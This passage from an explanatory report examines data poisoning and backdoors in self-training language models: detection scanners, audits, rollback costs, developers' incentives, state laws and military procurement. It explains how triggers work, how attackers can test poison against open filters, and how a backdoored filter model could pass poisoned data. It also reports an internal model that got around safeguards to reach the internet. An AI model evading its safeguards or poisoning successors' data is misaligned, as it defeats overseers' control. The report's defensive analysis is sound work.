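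Triggers are often less exact than attackers intend, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, and sometimes a single token does. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger in text the model has memorised, rather than guessing at random. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model to output memorised text, cuts the text into fragments and scores each fragment by how much it disturbs the model's normal behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output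 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger can lead to many different outputs, such as various kinds of insecure code.

The scanner also depends on the model reciting text related to its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. That text stood out clearly when the researchers compared the suspect model's internal activity with another model's, but a developer needs a suitable model for the comparison.

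A developer could instead try to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites monitors that read a model's internal activity and almost always detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. Running such a monitor while the model writes code or training data would give some protection against undiscovered backdoors. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which this kind of detection was brittle and depended on how much of the training data was poisoned.

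### Auditing for hidden behaviour

An audit looks for the behaviour, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and had learned not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

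With that tool, the agent succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from sample conversations. This is mildly encouraging for defending against poisoned web data, because the agent backdoor that best survived post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments also came from ordinary prose. But AuditBench's documents described the model itself, and the agent had been told there was something to find. The success rates don't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

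Newer tools have done well on favourable cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts.

Draganov and colleagues recommend audits of the trained model because filters failed against their poison, but their own audits gave mixed results. Asking the poisoned models directly about their preferences raised suspicion every time, but so did 30% of tests on a clean model, so a developer who stopped the loop at every alarm would often stop it unnecessarily. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditor scored the poisoned and clean models about the same, with or without a trigger.

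An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. In one ToxScreen model, which labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The developer would still want to fix such a model, but might spend weeks looking for a nonexistent attacker.

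### Going back to an earlier version

Removing a backdoor from a finished model remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Training on clean data weakens many backdoors only slowly. Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another. This halved the success of one type of backdoor but also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Removing 90% of the heads made another type of backdoor more effective, even as the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

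This makes an earlier version of the model the safest place to restart. Suppose a loop produces a new version every five hours, and the developer discovers a backdoor after 30 days, or 144 versions. If the developer knows the trigger and the backdoor has persisted since it first appeared, they can test the middle version to see which half to search next, and repeat this to find the last version without the backdoor in at most eight tests. Saving all 144 copies of a 900-billion-parameter model would take about 260 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and that much storage is a minor expense for a company that can train such a model.

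The developer then has to remove the bad pages and repeat the lost rounds. If that takes another 30 days and happens once a year, the loop would lose about 8% of its time. Repeating the rounds may be quicker than the original runs because most of the data is already there, but the developer has to replace anything the affected models wrote. If the bad pages stay in the training data, the backdoor will probably come back.

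Poison in pretraining data takes more compute to undo. In the runs with 500 gibberish documents, a copy of the model saved 20% of the way through training would have been trained on only about 100 of them, too few for a working backdoor. Restarting from that copy with clean data would mean repeating the last 80% of pretraining and all of post-training.

### The advantage of moving second

Anthropic argues that poisoning "somewhat" favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. An attacker who planted text in 2024 could not have designed it to evade a scanner Microsoft published in 2026. The developer can also run each new filter over saved crawls. Anthropic adds that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders can't prepare for a threat they don't know about.

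An attacker needs only one trigger that works, but a defender who doesn't know it has to search all the possibilities. Each new defence helps only against the kinds of poison its designers thought of. Attackers can also run open filters on their text before publishing it. Graf and colleagues gained little from using filters to rewrite comments, but the attackers who knew about TraceGuard did better.

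Moving second also helps a developer only if they take the time to inspect the data and the model. A company that pretrains a model over several months can scan the data repeatedly and audit the model for weeks before release. A developer whose loop completes a cycle every five hours loses most of that advantage. The attacker may even get to move second, because an attacker who can use each new version can check whether the last batch of poison worked and adjust the next one. The developer could keep the advantage by holding back new web data for a few months while scanners improve, but the model would then learn about recent events and software later.

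### When the loop trains its own filter

Most of these tests relied on a filter, judge or auditor from outside the poisoned system. In a self-training loop, the model that judges the next round's data may be a product of earlier rounds. It could carry a backdoor like one in ToxScreen, which made models label harmful requests as "safe" when the trigger was present. The strongest versions did this 96–100% of the time in four of the six models. Those four mislabeled harmful requests without the trigger at most 14% of the time.

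Suppose the filter in the worked example had a similar backdoor. It would let through all 250 documents that contained the trigger. Testing it on known examples would reveal no problem, because it would still remove 90% of other poison and 1% of clean documents. The attacker would first have to get the backdoor into the filter, which is much harder than posting comments. Hughes and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning the models directly on data that was usually 10% poisoned.

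A gradual decline in the filter's catch rate could also matter. If 1,000 gibberish documents arrive in each round and the filter catches 90%, 100 remain, which was too few to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If the filter's successor catches 75%, 250 remain, which was enough. The developer might not notice this change by counting the documents the filter removes, because nearly all of them are clean anyway.

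The obvious precaution is to keep an old model as a fixed filter and compare its decisions with the new model's. Some detection methods also need a clean model for comparison. *BackFlush* (2026), for example, trains a harmless new backdoor into both a suspect model and a clean one, because a model that already has a backdoor should learn another more easily. After many rounds of self-training, a developer may have no model known to be clean unless they set one aside at the start.

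A fixed filter may not recognise new software or new kinds of attack, and its pretraining data may already have been poisoned. A filter from another company gives some protection, but less than it appears to if both companies trained on Common Crawl, since the same planted pages could have reached both models. Simple rules about length, repetition and odd word frequencies can't inherit a backdoor, and they catch the crudest poison, such as gibberish, so a developer has good reason to keep them even when a model filters better overall.

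## Whether AI developers accept the risk

No filter or audit catches all poisoned data, so a developer who keeps training on new web text accepts some chance of a poisoned model. Anthropic is one such developer. Its system card (a document about a model's training and tests) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, lists public web text among the training data, along with other datasets and text written by other models. Anthropic gathers pages with its own crawler, ClaudeBot, and cleans the data with methods that include removing duplicates and running classifiers. This description is too general to show whether any classifier looks for poisoned data.

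Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the 250-document study that pretraining on public web text exposes models like Claude to poisoning. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk consider data poisoning mainly by its own models rather than by outsiders. The February 2026 *Risk Report* examines whether Claude might poison the training data of later models, since the company uses Claude heavily to write code and generate data. It rates the overall risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible". A separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out threats that involve deliberate harm by people, which would exclude an attacker planting web pages. According to *Making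 sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 risk report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Poisoning by outsiders isn't a separate category, though Anthropic could still be working on it.

The August report also contained a review by one of Anthropic's own models. Its objections, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, were that a mechanism for keeping some data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This shows that a leading developer can fail to exclude even data it has decided to exclude, though it isn't evidence of an attack.

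### Delays for other reasons

Leading developers sometimes delay training over security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay freed staff for security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

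Neither company gave poisoned data as the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there had been no safety or security incident, nor a credible concern about one, which seems to rule out a suspected poisoning. A developer could discard a poisoned run without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of how often this happens. But six weeks is long enough for a thorough audit of data or models, and both companies have shown that they will accept a delay for a security problem they consider serious enough.

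### Who pays for a backdoor

A developer deciding whether to use new web data in a round can compare the gain, G, with the expected loss from a backdoor. In a simplified version, using the data pays if

G > p × [c × R + (1 − c) × u × L]

Here p is the chance that the round produces a working backdoor, and c is the chance that the developer catches it before release. R is the cost of discarding and repeating the round. u is the chance that an attacker uses a backdoor the developer missed, and L is the developer's loss if that happens.

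Nobody outside the companies has reliable values for these quantities, and the companies may not have them either. But an invented example shows how the decision can go wrong. Suppose fresh data is worth $50 million per round, the chance of a backdoor is 2%, the developer catches 40% of backdoors, and repeating a round costs $20 million. An attacker uses half of the backdoors the developer misses, and each attack costs users $10 billion, of which the developer has to pay back $1 billion.

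The developer's expected loss is then about $6 million per round, far less than the $50 million gain, so the developer goes ahead. Counting users' losses in full raises the expected loss to about $60 million, which exceeds the gain unless users also benefit a great deal from the fresher model.

The developer will also spend too little on checking. A better audit that catches 80% of backdoors would save the developer about $4 million per round, but save the developer and users together about $40 million. If each day of delay costs $2 million, the developer would wait up to two days for the audit, even though waiting up to 20 would be worthwhile overall.

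A triggered backdoor makes this gap especially wide, because the developer can sell the model as usual and the damage happens later on a customer's computer. General degradation reduces the developer's own sales, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it without outside pressure.

Developers may even see searching for backdoors as against their interests. If they find one, they have to repeat expensive work or knowingly release a compromised model. By not searching, they can say they knew of no problem, though that excuse is weaker if courts and customers expect them to search.

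In its February report, Anthropic concludes that its development so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because its position in the industry allows it to do beneficial things. This judgement is about the whole company, not web data, but it shows that Anthropic is willing to proceed with risks it considers low.

### Pressure to go ahead and pressure to wait

Competition makes every delay more damaging to a developer, and Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged this. Amodei has recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic has committed to only 14. The Straits Times interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The same article reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, a company that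 paused alone would also fall behind nearly twice as fast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A risk that developers can reduce with filters and audits is unlikely to lead it to that conclusion, and some fixes, such as extra filtering, require few resources.

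The lack of a publicly known catastrophe from web poisoning also encourages developers to go ahead. This is reasonable evidence that such attacks are not regularly causing obvious disasters, but much weaker evidence that released models contain no backdoors, because an attacker with a valuable backdoor would have good reason to save it for an important target.

Business customers who can switch suppliers give developers a reason to avoid the risk. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could stop most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, although one model embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace. A developer with such customers could lose a lot of revenue after a poisoning scandal. But customers can respond only to problems they hear about, and few can probably check a supplier's training data.

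Lawsuits could make developers bear more of the cost of harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Mowshowitz agrees but argues that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

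A customer harmed by a poisoned model would have to show that the model caused the harm and that the developer was careless. If the trigger appeared once in a long agent session and nobody kept the logs, proving that the model caused the harm might be impossible. Carelessness is also hard to prove when the best available scanners miss many backdoors. But leading developers can hardly call poisoning unforeseeable after Anthropic helped publish a study showing how few documents it can take. A company that skipped cheap, well-known filters would have a weak defence.

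### What the state transparency laws cover

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for most reports, and New York allows 72 hours. These duties would encourage developers to be cautious about data poisoning only if a poisoned model counted as an incident, which it usually would not under SB 53.

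SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

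A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer who found a backdoor before anyone used it would therefore not normally have to report it. A backdoor used to steal passwords from a few hundred companies would not usually qualify either. A poisoned coding agent that carried out a billion-dollar cyberattack without meaningful human oversight probably would, but the report would come too late to prevent the damage.

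It seems a stretch to argue that planting text on the web is an unauthorised change to the weights, because the developer makes the change itself by training on the text. Even if the argument succeeded, the law would count the change only if it led to a death or injury. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from tampering, but it doesn't specifically require them to check training data for poison.

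The law's computing threshold creates another gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer. A poisoned version of one of those models might fall outside the incident rules, however capable it was, unless Anthropic chose to treat it as covered. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it probably has similar gaps. Both laws could still have an indirect effect, since a developer that promises in its published framework to check for poisoning would have to do so.

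### What buyers accept for a lower price

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models offers some evidence of how businesses weigh price against uncertainty about training data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its developer usually doesn't publish the training data. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that US businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The report also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

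IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that investigators examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an AI assistant, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

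The third company, Anysphere, makes the Cursor code editor and is the closest to a self-training developer. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Anysphere also retrains Cursor's coding model on users' interactions every few hours. If it uses a base like Moonshot's for that model, any backdoor in the base could pass into every new version, and Anysphere could not inspect the data used to train the base.

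Companies in the wider market also seem to accept the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. In Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), security expert Mark Montgomery says that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

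Montgomery's conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customer data to China, so Airbnb did not ignore security. The report also does not show what proportion of companies rejected Chinese models, since the investigators chose three that used them. Download counts include people who try a model once and never deploy it.

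The buyers may also have judged the risk correctly. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), citing the news outlet Rest of World, reported in August that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The closest evidence comes from a CrowdStrike study described in FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The study suggests that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. To a user, this resembles a triggered backdoor, but it could be a side effect of training the models to follow Chinese censorship rules. FDD's headline raises the possibility that the behavior is intentional, but the pattern doesn't establish that.

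The comparison with web data is imperfect in other ways. A buyer chooses among a few known suppliers and can test one fixed model for weeks, while a web-trained loop takes in text from millions of strangers and keeps changing. A bad customer-service model is also easier to replace than a base model that has shaped several later ones. A frontier developer has more to lose than Airbnb, but it also has more money for audits. So the House report supports only the conclusion that some large companies will use a model without knowing what it learned from if it is cheap, it works well, and nobody has shown them a specific fault.

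### What a pause between rounds would cost

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days suggests how much speed a developer might give up for safety. His stated reasons were to keep AI self-improvement from accelerating out of control and to give safety work time to catch up. He did not cite poisoning, but a pause to check data or models would delay development by about as much.

If a round takes T days and the loop sits idle for another w days, it runs at T/(T + w) of its original pace. A 60-day wait lengthens a 90-day cycle to 150 days, which cuts the pace to 60%, or from about four rounds a year to about 2.4. A 90-day wait halves the pace, to about two rounds a year.

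| Length of a round | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 60-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |

These figures overstate the slowdown if work continues during the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment, which bars only the new model from research on improving future models, and only for its first 14 days, so researchers can keep using the previous model. If the previous model is 80% as useful as the new one, it would do 48 days' worth of the next round's work during a 60-day wait, leaving 42 days for the new model. The round would take 102 days instead of 150, and the loop would run at 88% of its original pace.

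Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar conclusion with a much more detailed forecasting model. They estimate that a 60-day wait after each new frontier model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the previous model is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over the six further generations of Claude that he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

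A pause over suspected poison could slow the loop more than these estimates suggest. If auditors are worried only about the newest model, the previous one can keep working. If they suspect that the poison entered several rounds ago, the previous model may have the same backdoor, and the developer would have to fall back on a much older one or stop. But a developer that already waits 60 days for other reasons could run routine checks on its new model during that time without slowing the loop further.

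## Whether militaries accept the risk

Armed forces have enemies with a strong motive to plant a backdoor, so they should be among the most cautious buyers of AI. Their exposure to web data depends on whether they buy a model from a company, train one on their own data, or let a system keep learning in the field.

### Bought, trained in-house, or learning in the field

The US military buys commercial models on a large scale. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's generative AI platform, had reached more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, nine months after its launch. The department had just added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed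 in May to put their AI on classified networks. Models like these learn largely from web text, so the military also gets any poisoning that a company fails to catch.

Models trained on military data are harder for outsiders to tamper with. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that identifies objects in images and video. Such software normally learns from labelled military imagery, which nobody can alter by posting comments on a website. An attacker would need an insider, a careless contractor or access to a shared dataset.

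The military often combines bought models with its own data. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir owns and licenses to the Army, analyses satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Defence and intelligence agencies also fine-tune public models on their own data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that a poisoned public model can enter classified work this way without anyone breaching a classified network. The agency's own training might not remove the poison, since Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training.

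A system that learned in the field would collect data from its own sensors, train on it and deploy the new version, perhaps without anyone checking it. No armed force is publicly known to run one, although a secret programme could exist. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that take in feeds from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically, but these agents aren't known to retrain themselves on that data. The Army already worries about attacks on them. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an official said (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*).

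Hershkovitz considers vehicle fleets that continuously learn from their sensors "particularly exposed", because a few compromised vehicles could upload false data that affects the whole fleet. The example is hypothetical and mostly about civilian vehicles. There is no known military self-training loop, so the best evidence of what armed forces would tolerate is how they treat models that somebody else has trained.

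### What Congress has ordered

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires (US Congress, 2025). The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including "data poisoning risks", and the department must then write it into its contracts. The definition of a covered system includes the data used to develop it, so the rules could apply to a company's web corpus. A company is unlikely to pretrain a separate frontier model for the Pentagon, so a strict rule could also change how it trains its civilian models.

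Congress also limited how strict the rules can be. The secretary has to weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development and deployment. Under that test, the secretary probably could not require an audit of every web page, but might easily justify requiring hashes and provenance records.

Section 1512 (US Congress, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security and lists threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) includes data poisoning in this list in its summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, but the phrase appears only in section 1513. The policy could still cover poisoning as a form of supply-chain attack.

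Section 1533 (US Congress, 2025) sets up a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models, with requirements for testing, security and documentation of how developers built them. The department must then assess all its major AI systems.

| Requirement | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Report to Congress on current AI security (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | Apparently not published |
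| Progress update to Congress (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Security framework and contract rules (section 1513) | None | Apparently not published |
| Assessment framework (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of major systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The department may have met its deadlines without publishing the documents. Congress told it to develop and implement the security policy but didn't require it to publish the policy, and the reports go to congressional committees. The department has published other AI guidance since June. In August, its chief information officer signed procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The department also issued buying guidance that supports presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological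 neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neither is known to be the policy that section 1512 requires.

The framework with the clearest mandate on poisoning may take the longest to arrive. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* that Section 1513 sets no deadline for it. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that checks contractors' security and took years to finalise. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's next phase. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes this to concern that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that contractors still have to assess themselves but won't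 need the planned outside certification for now. Self-assessment is a poor check on data poisoning, because a company can follow every procedure and sincerely report finding nothing even when its data is poisoned.

The assessments under section 1533 will also come late. By January 2028, GenAI.mil will have been in use for about two years. The definition of a major system excludes anything used only for research or development and not yet deployed in operations. A self-training loop in a military laboratory would therefore be exempt from assessment until the department deployed one of its models.

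The department may also lack people to do the work. By February 2026, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

A Senate bill from October 2026 would go further than the current law. According to Vincent, it would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report sabotage of their data or models. They would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and material weaknesses in a model within seven days of recognising them as material. A company that found a serious backdoor before anyone used it would probably have to tell the Pentagon, whereas California's SB 53 would not normally require a report. But the bill isn't law, and companies couldn't report backdoors they hadn't found.

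### Speed first

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January that puts speed first. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows adoption.

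The strategy's "AI Model Parity" requirement, which Courtney discusses in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, is meant to make new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. That is long enough to run some of the automated searches for backdoors described earlier. But many of those searches need the model's weights, which companies rarely give their customers, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon's contracts provide them. If a search finds something suspicious, 30 days leaves little time to work out whether it is a backdoor or harmless.

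Imperfect alignment is a separate problem from poor security, and Kraus considers cybersecurity one area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree. The presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, June 2026) asks for the most advanced models to be available "without delay". It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A backdoor would give an adversary that power, so the rule covers poisoning in principle.

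Enforcing it is much harder. The memorandum mentions contract clauses "or other means", along with testing. A clause can bar a company from switching a model off, but the company can't promise that text planted by a stranger had no effect, because its own scanners might miss the backdoor. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to write baseline security practices and testing methods, some of which may be classified, so stricter checks for poisoning could exist without the public knowing.

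The Pentagon's adoption of these models shows that it will use them widely without publicly requiring inspection of their training data. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has put responsibility for safeguarding models against exploitation on the companies. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that licensing a system like Maven also discourages the military from building the expertise to understand the system's risks.

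The department has accepted less risk than the number of GenAI.mil users suggests. Cody lists planning, administration, logistics and other routine work among GenAI.mil's uses, and a person can check a draft memo before sending it. Maven is stronger evidence that the military accepts the risk, because an error in targeting can kill people. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting decisions in Iran. But it isn't clear how much weight commanders gave to the language model's output, or how thoroughly the military had tested the model.

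The department is stricter about who makes a model than about what the model learned from. Section 1532 of the defence act bars it from using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whereas some American businesses use Chinese models freely. The ban blocks one obvious way for a foreign government to influence the department's models, but an American model can still learn from foreign propaganda on the web, as DFRLab found with Meta's Llama.

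### A supplier's influence over its own model

The US government has refused to accept one outside influence on a model, that of its developer. In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

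A known company's influence over a model works differently from that of the millions of unknown people who could have influenced it through the web, so rejecting the first while accepting the second isn't necessarily inconsistent. A supplier may be able to change a model with an update or refuse to provide the next version. Someone who planted text two years ago can't alter the model any further, although if that text created a backdoor, they could still choose when to trigger it.

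Refusing every model trained on the open web would also leave the Pentagon without a substitute of similar ability, whereas it had eight other companies to turn to when it excluded Anthropic. So the Anthropic case shows that the government will give up a capable model over a question of control when it has alternatives. It is much weaker evidence of what the government would do if it suspected that all its suppliers' models were poisoned.

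The dispute may not have been mainly about security. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Neither that case nor the one that led to the September ruling depended on whether anyone had poisoned Claude. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling.

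The June memorandum shows how the government might handle a suspect model it badly needs. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year for operational needs. A similar exception would be useful if the Pentagon found a weakness in a model during a war, since switching the model off could be more dangerous than continuing to use it carefully.

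### Decoys are not poisoned data

An enemy can mislead a military AI system without changing what it has learned. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which one side appeared to wipe out the other's artillery but had fired at decoy guns and imitation signals. Firing revealed its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units.

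The decoys deceived the sensors and the AI-assisted targeting, but nobody had tampered with training data. Once the attackers know about a decoy, they can ignore it, and the model is unchanged. Poisoned training data changes the model, so the error can return whenever the right conditions occur. Extra sensors and sceptical operators help against decoys, but fixing a poisoned model may require cleaning the data and retraining.

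Chinese doctrine for "counter-AI warfare" includes both data poisoning and deception. It calls for attacks on an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power, and a 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoor insertion among the methods. Most of the concrete activity Defense One describes is deception, such as drills with real and fake targets, or companies selling camouflage, inflatable radar vehicles and false-signal generators. Defense One gives no example of Chinese forces corrupting a foreign training set. The doctrine shows that China's military takes poisoning seriously, but it doesn't show that the military can poison data effectively.

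Specialists sometimes blur the distinction between poisoning a model and fooling an unpoisoned one. Hershkovitz illustrates hidden poisoning with an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues in which stickers made a vision model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the models in that experiment had not been poisoned.

In a system that learns in the field, however, a decoy could become poisoned data. Suppose a drone fleet photographs 10,000 vehicles in a week, 200 of them are decoys, and its model labels all 200 as real. Training the next model on those labels reinforces the mistake. The danger comes mainly from training before anyone has checked the labels, because once soldiers have inspected the wreckage and corrected them, the same photographs can be used to train the model to recognise decoys.

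Hershkovitz warns that a poisoned satellite classifier could go unnoticed for months because there is often no independent way to confirm its output. Errors in software that forecasts supplies or maintenance can look like ordinary drift. A military self-training loop built on data this hard to check could therefore be at risk even if it used nothing from the web.

China's military seems to recognise the danger to its own systems. Defense One reports that the military has recently issued guidance on how units should collect, label and track data, and that it trains commanders in when to overrule a machine. Its official policy is still that humans control life-and-death decisions. Following these rules would make an unattended self-training weapon less likely, but units may not follow them in a crisis.

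In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test battlefield AI against realistic attacks. SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The attacks include poisoned training data, physical patterns that deceive a model and theft of the model. This could help fill a large gap, because most poisoning studies have used laboratory models instead of complete military systems. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results, so SABER is evidence that the Pentagon considers the threat worth studying, but it doesn't yet show how serious the threat is.

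### Poisoning as a weapon

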